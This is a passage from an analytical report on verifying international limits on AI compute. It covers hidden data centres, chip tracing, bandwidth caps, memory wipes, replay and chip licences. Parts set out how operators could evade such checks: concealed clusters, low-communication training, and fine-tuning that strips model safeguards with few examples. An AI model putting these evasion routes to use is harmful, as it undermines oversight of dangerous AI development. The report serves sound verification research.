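Investigators can also trace chips through their buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announced a public dataset of AI chip ownership. Koopmanschap and Barten use it to show that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be matched to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers not individually identified in the data, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too. They estimate that around a million chips would stay unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

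Figures on who owns AI chips don't establish where the chips are. They come from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for the dataset, rather than from tracking the physical chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's calculation, but each spreads its chips over many sites.

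Working out where to look for a data centre is harder than recognising one in a picture, but public knowledge of locations has improved a great deal. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure from late 2025, when it had located 15 per cent of the world's AI chips by studying 13 large US sites. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 per cent of global AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Its researchers concentrate on the largest sites and warn that they could miss many below 100 MW, a threshold ten times the size at which Clymer's program succeeded.

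Smaller facilities also give inspectors fewer human sources. A large site needs building permits, suppliers, construction crews and permanent staff, so it may leave records, and someone involved might talk. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at the documents of companies that supply data centres, because these buildings need many specialised components besides chips. A facility with 100 chips employs few people and might never need a permit.

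### Deliberate hiding

All of these estimates assume that the operator does not try to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out that a state had deliberately hidden a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They describe their analysis of concealment as incomplete and very uncertain.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied one extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. It would release up to 200 MW of heat, which might seem easy to detect from space. But a current carries the heat away, and the rise in water temperature is roughly

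temperature rise = heat output / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

If a 200 MW cluster is 100 metres wide and its heat mixes to a depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres per second is enough to limit the warming of the surrounding seawater to 0.3°C. Coastal currents are usually faster than that, and a 0.3°C rise is within the natural variation of sea temperature. Underwater microphones might pick up the transformers' hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but wind farms and ships' generators hum at the same frequencies.

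Construction is much easier to spot, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that such a cluster needs. Maintenance would also expose the cluster, because crews would have to keep returning to the site unless the operator had a great deal of spare equipment. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

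Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would do better to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention. A cheater could also hide a facility inside a declared data centre, where the cooling and power supply could conceal the extra load. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

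An operator with a few chips has much less to hide. At the failure rate Meta experienced, a job running on 16 chips would be interrupted about once every four months.

### From 10,000 chips to 16

Kimi K3 runs on 16 H200s, or 16 H100-equivalents. The ratio of the detection floor to the need is therefore

10,000 / 16 = 625

A hidden facility at the limit of detection could run 625 copies of the model. If each copy ran at the speed one user measured on 16 H200s, together they would produce nearly eight billion tokens a day, enough for almost 800,000 people to use 10,000 each. A single copy would draw about 16 kW, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars. The container-sized facility with 100 chips, which has no distinctive cooling or power use, could run six copies.

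The ratio is not precise. If the true floor were 3,000 H100s, at the bottom of the gap in Clymer's sample, the ratio would still be almost 190. With the original floor, the ratio for Inkling, which runs on eight H200s, is 1,250. Better satellites or a better program might lower the floor severalfold, but detecting a rack of 16 chips in an office would require a different kind of evidence, because it has no outward sign that a satellite could photograph.

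A hidden site near the limit of detection could also train a strong model, which supports premise 1. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, close to what Thinking Machines used to pre-train Inkling. Two months would be enough for GPT-4. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a hidden site with 1,000 H100s to be hard to distinguish from other buildings, and such a site could repeat the pre-training of Kimi K2 in about three months. The reinforcement learning behind Kimi K2 Thinking would need a site of about the same size, so it could also escape a search based on images and power records.

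A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order, would take 10,000 H100s almost ten months. Frontier developers use far larger clusters to finish sooner, and inspectors can find those most reliably. Satellites and power records therefore detect only large amounts of compute (Premise 1), meaning roughly 10,000 chips in one place.

The size below which inspectors miss a facility may matter more over time. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so an agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover the same danger. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, two countries that distrust each other could no longer make a verifiable deal, because either might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

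### What intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could add

Intelligence agencies may have methods that open research doesn't describe, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and may already be able to find facilities with far fewer than 10,000 H100s. But IFP, a US think tank, recommends that agencies develop and deploy ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation. This suggests that existing methods need improvement, although a public recommendation is weak evidence about secret programmes.

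Physics limits some of the obvious ways to detect a hidden facility. A training run's heavy data traffic stays on the cluster's internal network, where outsiders can't easily intercept it. Sensors that pick up vibration or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. Once someone has downloaded an open model's weights, they can run a private copy without an internet connection.

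Whistleblowers are more promising, because they can report a facility that shows no visible signs. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and Baker and colleagues think they could work even if a developer splits its work over fairly small clusters. MIRI, a research institute that advocates halting the development of superhuman AI, argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that whistleblowers could expose even a secret training run spread over tens of thousands of small sites. It reasons that technicians would have to visit every site, and that nobody could guarantee they would all stay silent. Inspectors who found one site might also follow its network traffic to the others.

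This argument depends on the number of people who know. Suppose that each of them independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the operation in a given year. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is

1 − 0.99^*n*

If each person who knows about a secret project independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 per cent for 500 people and about 5 per cent for five. One reasonably skilled engineer can get K3 running on two servers, so whistleblowers are far more likely to expose a large secret project than a private copy. A private copy also has no network of other sites for inspectors to uncover.

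### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to searching for secret data centres. They expect covert sites to be hard to detect and think that distributed training will let many small data centres work as one. If every new chip went to a monitored facility, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Undeclared chips would wear out and fall behind newer ones over the years. Tracking could in principle make premise 1 false for accelerators, because a tracked chip is visible to inspectors whether it sits in a cluster of 100,000 or of 16.

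Smuggling despite US export controls shows that chips can go missing after they leave the factory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, enough for some 41,000 installations of 16 H100-equivalents each. Publicly alleged cases account for almost 300,000. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the diverted compute, but thought the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

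Some of the trade is in small quantities. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and each order could supply a dozen or more installations. Trade statistics also suggest that large flows go unrecorded. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

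No international registry tracked the smuggled chips, and selling them inside China is legal. An agreement would make smuggling harder if both governments enforced the rules and inspectors were at the factories. But to rule out even one hidden installation of 16 chips among 20.2 million, the count would need to be accurate to better than one in a million.

Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, shows how much this requirement depends on the agreement's purpose. Under the plan, the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips through customer records and the visibility of large sites. The group also calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an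 intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. If that is right, an agreement to prevent such an explosion could work for years without those chips being found. But 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips, enough to run K3 in nearly 19,000 places at once, which is too many for an agreement meant to keep such a model from terrorists.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only AI accelerators and leave it to later research whether consumer graphics cards could also be used for violations. A gaming card can already run a capable model with 32 billion parameters. Shops sell these cards to anyone and no proposed registry includes them, so even if inspectors tracked every accelerator, people who own gaming cards could still run and fine-tune such models undetected.

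## Checking that declared data centres only run approved inference

Even if inspectors could trace every accelerator to a declared data centre, the owner could still train a forbidden model there while claiming to serve customers. Inference-only verification is a set of methods for checking that declared hardware runs existing models and does not train new ones, so that people can keep using AI under an agreement that stops or slows its development.

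The methods have to work between rival governments, so most designs assume that the verifier can't trust anything the prover's chips report, including a signed attestation. The verifier instead relies on measures outside the chips, such as limiting the traffic between racks, making the prover clear the chips' memory, repeating a sample of the work, or demanding a mathematical proof of what the chips computed.

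The checks only need to slow training on declared chips, not make it impossible. A government that has hidden a share *s* of its chips can always train on those at roughly *s* times the speed of its whole stock, so slowing the declared chips by much more than a factor of 1/*s* gains little. The AI Futures Project estimates that 1.5 per cent of chips would be hidden under Plan A, which puts the largest useful slowdown at about 67-fold. With the group's most optimistic figure of 0.1 per cent, it is 1,000-fold.

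### Limiting the traffic between racks

The chips in a large data centre sit in racks, and a modern rack may contain 72 of them, tightly wired together. In ordinary large-scale training, different racks run copies of the model on different data and combine their gradients after every step. In inference, each copy handles its own requests, so the copies need to exchange little data.

Racks usually connect to a fast backend network, which carries gradients, and a frontend network, which carries requests and answers. Inspectors could remove the backend cables, but in a modern data centre the frontend can also move a very large gradient in seconds. The verifier would therefore also have to cap each rack's frontend traffic at a level that lets text through but delays gradients.

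Take a cap of 10 MB per second and a model with a trillion parameters, with one byte for each number in the update:

transfer time = 10¹² bytes / 10⁷ bytes per second = 10⁵ seconds

That is about 28 hours. A training step might normally take ten seconds, so a developer who synchronised after every step would train about 10,000 times more slowly.

How low the cap can go depends on what customers use the models for. Joshua Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* divides Google's 480 trillion tokens a month by an estimate of its number of chips, gets about 20 KB per second of incoming text for a rack with 100 H100-equivalents, and so considers a cap of 100 KB per second. The company Lucid Computing recommends 125 MB per second, assuming newer chips working at full capacity and customers who send many images. The slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so it is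 1,250 times larger at 100 KB per second than at 125 MB per second.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a small prototype under MIRI's supervision. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and installed software that counted the bytes passing between them. Training two small language models produced 2 to 3 GB of traffic per second. Answering text requests produced about 10 KB per second, and generating images produced up to 700 KB per second. A limit of 1 MB per second separated training from inference, but loading a model onto the chips also exceeded it. They suggest sending weights through a server that the verifier controls, which would first check that the model is approved.

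Sarbakysh and Moskvin think simple monitors and limiters would take a couple of person-weeks to install, and the traffic can stay encrypted because only its volume matters. But their software ran on the prover's own machines, and they call this version trivially easy to fool. An agreement between rivals would need limiters on the cables, protected against tampering. A test on four chips is also weak evidence that the method would work in a data centre with thousands.

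### Training that needs little communication

Developers have their own reason to reduce traffic, because less traffic lets them train across several sites. In DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing the accumulated change with the others. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it with 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. Their alarm still went off, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second. But an operator who expected the alarm could send the same data more slowly, so this result is weaker evidence for the alarm than it looks. The more important measure is how long the exchanges take under a hard cap on bandwidth.

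SparseLoCo, a later method, also compresses each change by sending only its most important parts. Its developers found that a model with two billion parameters, trained as 16 separate copies, did as well as one trained normally. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, used SparseLoCo with an exchange every 30 steps and compressed each change 146-fold from 32-bit numbers. Applying those figures to a trillion parameters gives

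4 × 10¹² bytes / 146 ≈ 27 GB per exchange

At 10 MB per second, 27 GB takes about 46 minutes to send. Thirty steps of ten seconds take five minutes, so sending the data lengthens each cycle from five minutes to about 51, a tenfold slowdown. This is well short of the 67-fold target, but a cap of 1 MB per second would raise the slowdown to about 90-fold.

The estimate is rough because Covenant-72B had only 20 copies, and a frontier data centre would need thousands. Nobody has compared Covenant-72B with the same model trained normally, so the compression may have reduced its quality somewhat.

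Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* adds two obstacles to training. Each group of chips, or pod, would have only enough memory to run today's largest models. A router would also send every request to a random pod, so one pod could not reliably pass its intermediate results to another. Training a model with 60 trillion parameters, which Lucid takes to be ten times the current maximum, would need the memory of 36 to 71 pods. Lucid estimates that these obstacles would make the training take at least 350 times as long. Anthropic's Claude generated the analysis behind this estimate, and Lucid has not yet built the system or had it tested against attacks. Lucid says the guarantee is weaker for models smaller than today's largest.

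Reinforcement learning is harder to block because most of it is inference. Clymer considers a government that hides 5 per cent of its chips. The declared chips could generate attempts at problems while the hidden ones used the best attempts to update the weights. Only those attempts and an occasional new version of the model would have to cross the cap. Clymer thinks bandwidth limits alone might hardly slow this down, and names three stronger conditions, any one of which would probably stop it with current algorithms:

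- The verifier can show that approved inference accounts for more than 95 per cent of the chips' work or memory.
- The prover wipes the chips' memory every few minutes.
- Replay is so exact that less than 0.01 per cent of the output is unexplained.

Clymer first doubted that anyone could meet these conditions at short notice, but later judged that the first and third were probably workable. For the first, a verifier could give the chips timed puzzles and infer from slow replies that they are running other work. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested such puzzles in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* and describe the results as heuristic indicators of use rather than proofs.

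### Wiping the memory

A wipe destroys all data a rack has accumulated since the last one, including partly trained weights. The verifier then lets only approved models in through a fast channel, and everything else must enter through a capped channel.

The prover has to show that the memory is empty. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, explains how the engineering company Amodo Design does this. The verifier sends a short random seed, from which the machine computes a long series of hashes, each depending on earlier ones, until they fill the memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows a millisecond for each reply. The processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, but recreating a missing one would take at least 65,536. A correct reply therefore shows that the hash was in memory, taking up space that nothing else could use.

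Amodo Design first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and overwrote more than 1.9 GB of its 2 GB of working memory. It then measured the speed on a server with H200s. Scaling that result up to one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system gives an estimate of 43 minutes to wipe the working memory. This corrects an earlier calculation in which the engineers left out part of the security requirement. Wiping disks is much slower. The test drive averaged 160 MB per second, and at that speed wiping the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system would take over 24 hours.

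Solid-state drives also keep some capacity in reserve that the computer can't normally reach. By one reading of Amodo Design's figures, a full rack holds about 110 TB of this reserve. Clymer calculates that ruling out a hidden 1 GB model in a rack of 100 chips requires wiping 99.995 per cent of the memory, which is impossible with that much capacity out of reach. The simplest remedy is to keep all drives outside the racks and load approved weights from a shared store.

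Clymer's second condition requires a wipe every few minutes, but a wipe takes 43 minutes even without drives. Wiping once a day would take up about 3 per cent of the chips' time, and every two hours more than a third. Filling the memory over the fast backend network might cut the time to minutes, but this is only a suggestion so far. For now, wipes work best as an addition to bandwidth limits, because they force the prover to send everything through the capped channel again.

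### Replaying a sample of the outputs

A verifier can check the computation itself by replaying it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, sets out a full design. Taps on the network cables record everything that enters or leaves a group of racks. They send the verifier only hashes, and the prover keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover has to deliver the matching requests and answers to a sealed computer room on the site. Computers in that room run the declared model on the same requests and compare the new answers with the delivered ones.

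A tap must also stop the prover from hiding messages in the timing or formatting of ordinary traffic. The device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is meant to remove these hidden messages while it records the traffic, though the paper covers only text services for outside customers.

As in Shavit's scheme, the verifier only needs to check a random sample of outputs. With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a prover who falsifies 1 per cent of outputs, whatever the size of the data centre. If the replay computers had 1 per cent of the data centre's capacity and worked a tenth as efficiently, they could still repeat one computation in every thousand, and a prover could expect to falsify only about a thousand computations before being caught.

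This works best if the replayed answer matches exactly. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so the same request can give slightly different answers. According to Clymer, current prototypes must tolerate mismatches in about 1 per cent of outputs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers reports that Cankaya has since reproduced inference exactly, even on different hardware, by recording the original machine's setup. The record includes the type of chip, the software versions, how the operator divided the model between chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these changes during normal service.

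Cankaya's demonstration used a model with four billion parameters. Critics reply that a single unpredictable component anywhere in a large system would break the match, and that engineers would have to retest everything after each software update. Thinking Machines says that software designed to give repeatable results slows its training runs by about 5 per cent, so the slowdown, at least, looks acceptable.

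A perfect match proves only that the declared program ran, so the verifier must also check that this program isn't training a model. It can do this directly by accepting only approved weights and inference code. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't require seeing the program. They call a workload compartmentalised if it splits into separate computations, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of arithmetic. They argue that inference naturally has this property and that a frontier training run can't have it, even with an algorithm designed to pass the test.

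Training needs far more input than inference. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 MB, while training on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much. Splitting the training into small steps doesn't avoid this, because each step needs the current state of the training run as input. For Kimi K3 that state is 10 to 20 TB, at least five million times the size of the prompt.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

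A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. The prover could publish a hash of a model's weights and then prove, without revealing the weights, that they produced a certain answer.

These proofs take a great deal of computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the time at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. It proposes a check that needs less computing, in which the prover commits to a record of the whole computation and reveals a few random parts of it. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. The chip could process them without a proof in well under a second, so the proof multiplied the work by a few thousand. In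 another experiment, on tiny models, a proof that also reproduced the chip's exact rounding took over a million times as long as the original computation.

Random sampling makes even proofs that take a million times as much computing as the original work practical. A data centre that uses 0.1 per cent of its computing on such proofs can prove one token in every billion. A cheating prover could then falsify about a billion tokens before expecting to be caught, which would smuggle out a few gigabytes at a few bytes per token.

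Specialists objected that a proof might have to cover every earlier token in the conversation, which would require 10,000 times as much computation for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. The prover can avoid this by publishing hashes of the key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens, and proving only the newest step. But a falsified step could then hide data in the new cache entries as well as in the token. For K3, these entries take up about 30 KB per token, so the estimate of how much data could leak rises from a few gigabytes to about 30 TB.

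For pre-training, 30 TB is still a tight limit, because it holds only thirty uncompressed updates of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Another weakness of the proofs is that programming mistakes in earlier proof systems have let people prove false statements. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more optimistic and argue that such proofs could cover frontier training itself, which would let a verifier check permitted runs as well as rule out forbidden ones.

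### Would these methods catch fine-tuning?

These methods mostly target large training runs, and fine-tuning moves much less data. The low-rank adapter in the earlier example takes up 0.5 GB for a model with 32 billion parameters. At the same ratio, an adapter for a trillion-parameter model would have 7.8 billion numbers and take up 15.6 GB. The table compares how long each adapter would take to transfer under the proposed caps.

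| Cap per rack or pod | Full update, trillion parameters (1 TB) | Adapter, trillion parameters (15.6 GB) | Adapter, 32 billion parameters (0.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 MB per second | 2.2 hours | 2 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 10 MB per second | 28 hours | 26 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 MB per second | 12 days | 4.3 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 KB per second | 116 days | 43 hours | 83 minutes |

Pre-training has to exchange updates many thousands of times, but a finished adapter needs to leave the rack only once, or not at all if the operator uses it in the rack that trained it. The job with 10,000 examples that cost about $140 on Tinker would take less than an hour on one server of eight chips. Its training text is about 40 MB, which would take four seconds to transfer under a cap of 10 MB per second, so a bandwidth limit would not expose the job or noticeably slow it.

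The runs that Sarbakysh and Moskvin caught were fine-tuning jobs, but they updated all the weights and spread the work over two servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave adapters as an open question and note that the limits don't prevent small training jobs inside a cluster. Looking at traffic within a server may not help either because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, training and inference both divide a model between neighbouring chips.

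Wipes would delete an adapter, but a job that takes less than an hour fits between daily wipes. After each wipe, the operator would have to bring the adapter back through the capped channel. At 10 MB per second, wipes every few minutes would stop the operator from reloading the 15.6 GB adapter but not the 0.5 GB one.

Replay against approved weights is much more effective, because an adapted model computes different results. It may still produce the same words in many places, so Cankaya suggests recording hashes of the model's intermediate results as well. Suppose a data centre has 100 pods that each produce 100,000 tokens a second, and one person secretly uses an adapted model to generate 1.5 million tokens a day. Those are fewer than two in every million tokens the data centre produces. A verifier who replayed one token in a thousand would check about 1,500 of them every day. A verifier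 who replayed only 10,000 tokens a day would need almost six months to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

Exact matching is essential because a verifier who has to excuse mismatches in 1 per cent of outputs could miss 8.6 billion tokens a day at this data centre, enough for a service with hundreds of thousands of users. The same tolerance could also let someone smuggle out an adapter undetected. At Clymer's cap of 100 KB per second, sending out the 0.5 GB adapter in 1 per cent of the traffic would take about six days. At Clymer's target of 0.01 per cent, it would take 19 months.

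The limits on input and arithmetic that Reuter and colleagues propose protect less well against small jobs. If each computation may read a million tokens, the job with 10,000 examples exceeds the input limit only tenfold and the arithmetic limit about 90-fold, compared with a factor of a million for pre-training. A job with 100 examples of 1,000 tokens, repeated three times, stays within both limits, and researchers have removed even tamper-resistant safeguards with fewer than 100 examples. The finished adapter is far too large to count as a permitted input, so the operator would have to repeat the training for every answer, but someone who needed only a few answers might accept that.

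These limits also don't show which model is running. An operator could fine-tune a model elsewhere and declare it from the start as the data centre's model. Its answers could then be reproduced exactly from small inputs. To catch this, the verifier has to compare the declared weights with an approved list or ask where they came from. Baker and colleagues suggest that any model used for large-scale inference should have a declared training history. A zero-knowledge proof could also show that the weights are on the list. However, the 30 TB that might escape under sparse sampling would hold almost 2,000 of the larger adapters.

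Some researchers look for physical signs of training instead. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier from nine signals, such as power draw and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs, including 42 of LoRA fine-tuning and 421 attempts to disguise training. The chip reports these signals itself, so a dishonest owner could falsify them.

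*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) avoids this problem by using physical measurements, and reports that its classifiers recognised at least 94 per cent of undisguised training. The researchers tested four disguises, one of them based on LoRA, on 17 models and found that each made the training less efficient. But owners have a lot of control over power draw. In one demonstration, Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote a training program whose power use over time roughly traced the outline of a reclining man. Power measurements could help inspectors decide which racks to examine, but they are weak evidence on their own.

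### Keeping users' data and developers' methods secret

Replay is the best of these methods at catching fine-tuning, but it also exposes the most information. The verifier's computers have to handle the model's weights and users' conversations, both of which a rival government would want.

Cankaya proposes letting the data into the sealed room but almost nothing out, without requiring either side to trust the other's chips. The room would contain at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set would receive the same data and repeat the work, and a result would leave only if all the sets produce the same one. That result would normally be little more than the hashes the verifier asked about. Glass splitters on the optical cables would give both sides a copy of every outgoing signal, and the prover's equipment would retransmit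 the signal to remove anything hidden in its timing or light.

There is a precedent in nuclear arms control, where engineers built devices that analysed the radiation from a warhead and showed inspectors only whether it passed, without revealing the design. Cankaya's system would handle far more complicated data and would have to operate in every monitored data centre. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of what the hardware it monitors costs, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

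The size of a model's weights gives them some protection. If physical shielding held leaks to one kilobit per second, the weights of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years to leak. Researchers have compressed weights 16-fold with little loss, which would cut that to about 16 years. But an idea for a better training method, or a politician's conversation with a chatbot, might fit in a few pages and leak much faster. Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits from the sealed room could matter. The verifier could also rig its computer to leak one bit each time its output differed from the others', so the two sides would have to agree on how many mismatches to tolerate.

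*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes three arrangements for repeating the work confidentially. The prover could repeat it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier could repeat it inside one that the prover controls, or the prover could supply zero-knowledge proofs. The method of Reuter and colleagues also lets the prover keep its program secret. But a verifier who learns only that the inputs were small and the answers reproducible can't tell an approved model from a fine-tuned copy. Secrecy is easier to protect when the approved model is open-weight, because the weights are already public and only the users' data needs protection.

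### Chips outside the declared sites

All four methods require inspectors to reach the cables or the machines, so they can't detect anything at an undeclared site. A government could combine hidden and declared chips, as in Clymer's example, or train entirely on hidden ones. MIRI describes a simulation by Robi Rahman in which a developer trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP on many small groups of chips, each below the size that would trigger monitoring. The hardware would cost just under $4 billion, which Rahman considers unappealing but not prohibitive for someone determined to build frontier AI.

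Replay also can't check private copies of open models, because requests to them never pass through a monitored cable. For inference spread over many small sites, *Beyond Training* (2026) relies instead on controlling the accelerators.

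## Controls built into AI chips

A function built into AI chips is present even in servers that inspectors don't know about. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term hardware-enabled mechanism for a built-in function that serves an AI policy goal. The mechanism can be in the AI chip or in other equipment such as network switches. A firmware update is sometimes enough to add one without new hardware.

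Some of these mechanisms only give an outside party information, for example about where a chip is or how much work it has done. Others restrict the chip by slowing it, switching it off or limiting which other chips it can exchange data with. Restrictions work without an inspector, while information is useful only if somebody acts on it, but a fault in a restriction could disable an honest owner's chips.

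A private company might own 16 H200s in two servers, run Kimi K3 on them for its staff, and sometimes use one server to fine-tune Inkling to remove its safeguards. O'Gara and colleagues don't design their mechanisms for this case. They argue that governing the few developers who train frontier models, often on more than 100,000 H100s, is more feasible and more desirable than governing the many startups and academics who also use AI chips. The mechanisms might still have side effects on the company.

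### Location verification

The usual method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its own private key and returns it. If the round trip takes time *t*, then

distance to chip ≤ signal speed × *t* / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 1,000 km away, or 1,500 km if its owner found a route at the full speed of light. The nearest part of China is about 1,900 km away, so the reply shows that the chip is not in China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes officials using this method to check chips sold to Malaysia. Replies to several servers at known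 locations narrow the position further.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives an estimated median accuracy of about 60 miles for location verification. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Either is enough to tell most countries apart but not neighboring buildings.

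Delay-based location checks are cheap. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, and fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide. In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne judged these checks the most promising approach and estimated that a smaller network would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

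An owner gains nothing by delaying a chip's replies to location checks, because a regulator can treat a chip that might be in a forbidden place as if it were there. To cheat, the owner would have to speed up the replies, perhaps with a private fibre line, or copy the chip's private key to another chip at the permitted address. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. The method identified up to 100 per cent of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

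If the company with 16 chips bought them legally, the chips' location reports would be true and reveal nothing about K3 or Inkling. The location check would help if the chips were smuggled. The company could also disconnect the servers from the internet, since K3 runs without a connection. If the law required chips to reply regularly and somebody had recorded who bought them, a chip that stopped replying would be a reason to investigate. But many legitimate developers also keep their servers offline for security, so investigators would get false leads.

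### Usage metering

A meter inside the chip counts the chip's work, and the chip signs the total so that a regulator can check where the figure came from. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. However, Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner can reach them through the firmware. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest way to build a meter, but also the weakest against a hostile owner.

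Even a perfect meter would record little compute at the company. Running K3 at the speed one user measured on 16 H200s takes about 10²¹ FLOP a year, so the company would need 100,000 years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the 2023 US executive order. If it ran all its chips at full speed, it would still need about 200 years. The fine-tuning job with 10,000 examples would add less than 1 per cent to the year's total.

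A threshold low enough to cover the company would also cover almost everyone who uses an AI chip seriously, because a single H100 at full speed performs 10²¹ FLOP in under 12 days. Puri, whom Ansari cites, similarly concludes that thresholds low enough to stop attacks with miniature AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

Measuring memory reads as well as FLOP would help a little. A lightly used language model reads a lot of memory for each operation it performs, so a meter that recorded both might show that the company was running one. It would not distinguish an approved model from a forbidden one, because both would produce the same pattern.

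### Licences that expire

Under offline licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid licence, which is a short file signed by an authority. Each licence permits a fixed amount of work, after which the chip stops or slows down until the owner obtains another. Intel already sells a similar service, Intel On Demand, where customers pay to unlock functions of a chip they own.

James Petrie, one of O’Gara's co-authors, first designed a version that uses the security hardware in existing chips. It would be quick to introduce, but an attacker might defeat it by breaking a single component. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in every new chip. Each block controls some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and works through the same cycle:

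1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the operation it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a key wired permanently into its circuit, and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts.

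The random number prevents an owner from using an old licence again. Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, which comes to about 3.65 trillion licences. The chance that a new number matches any earlier one is

3.65 × 10¹² / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁶

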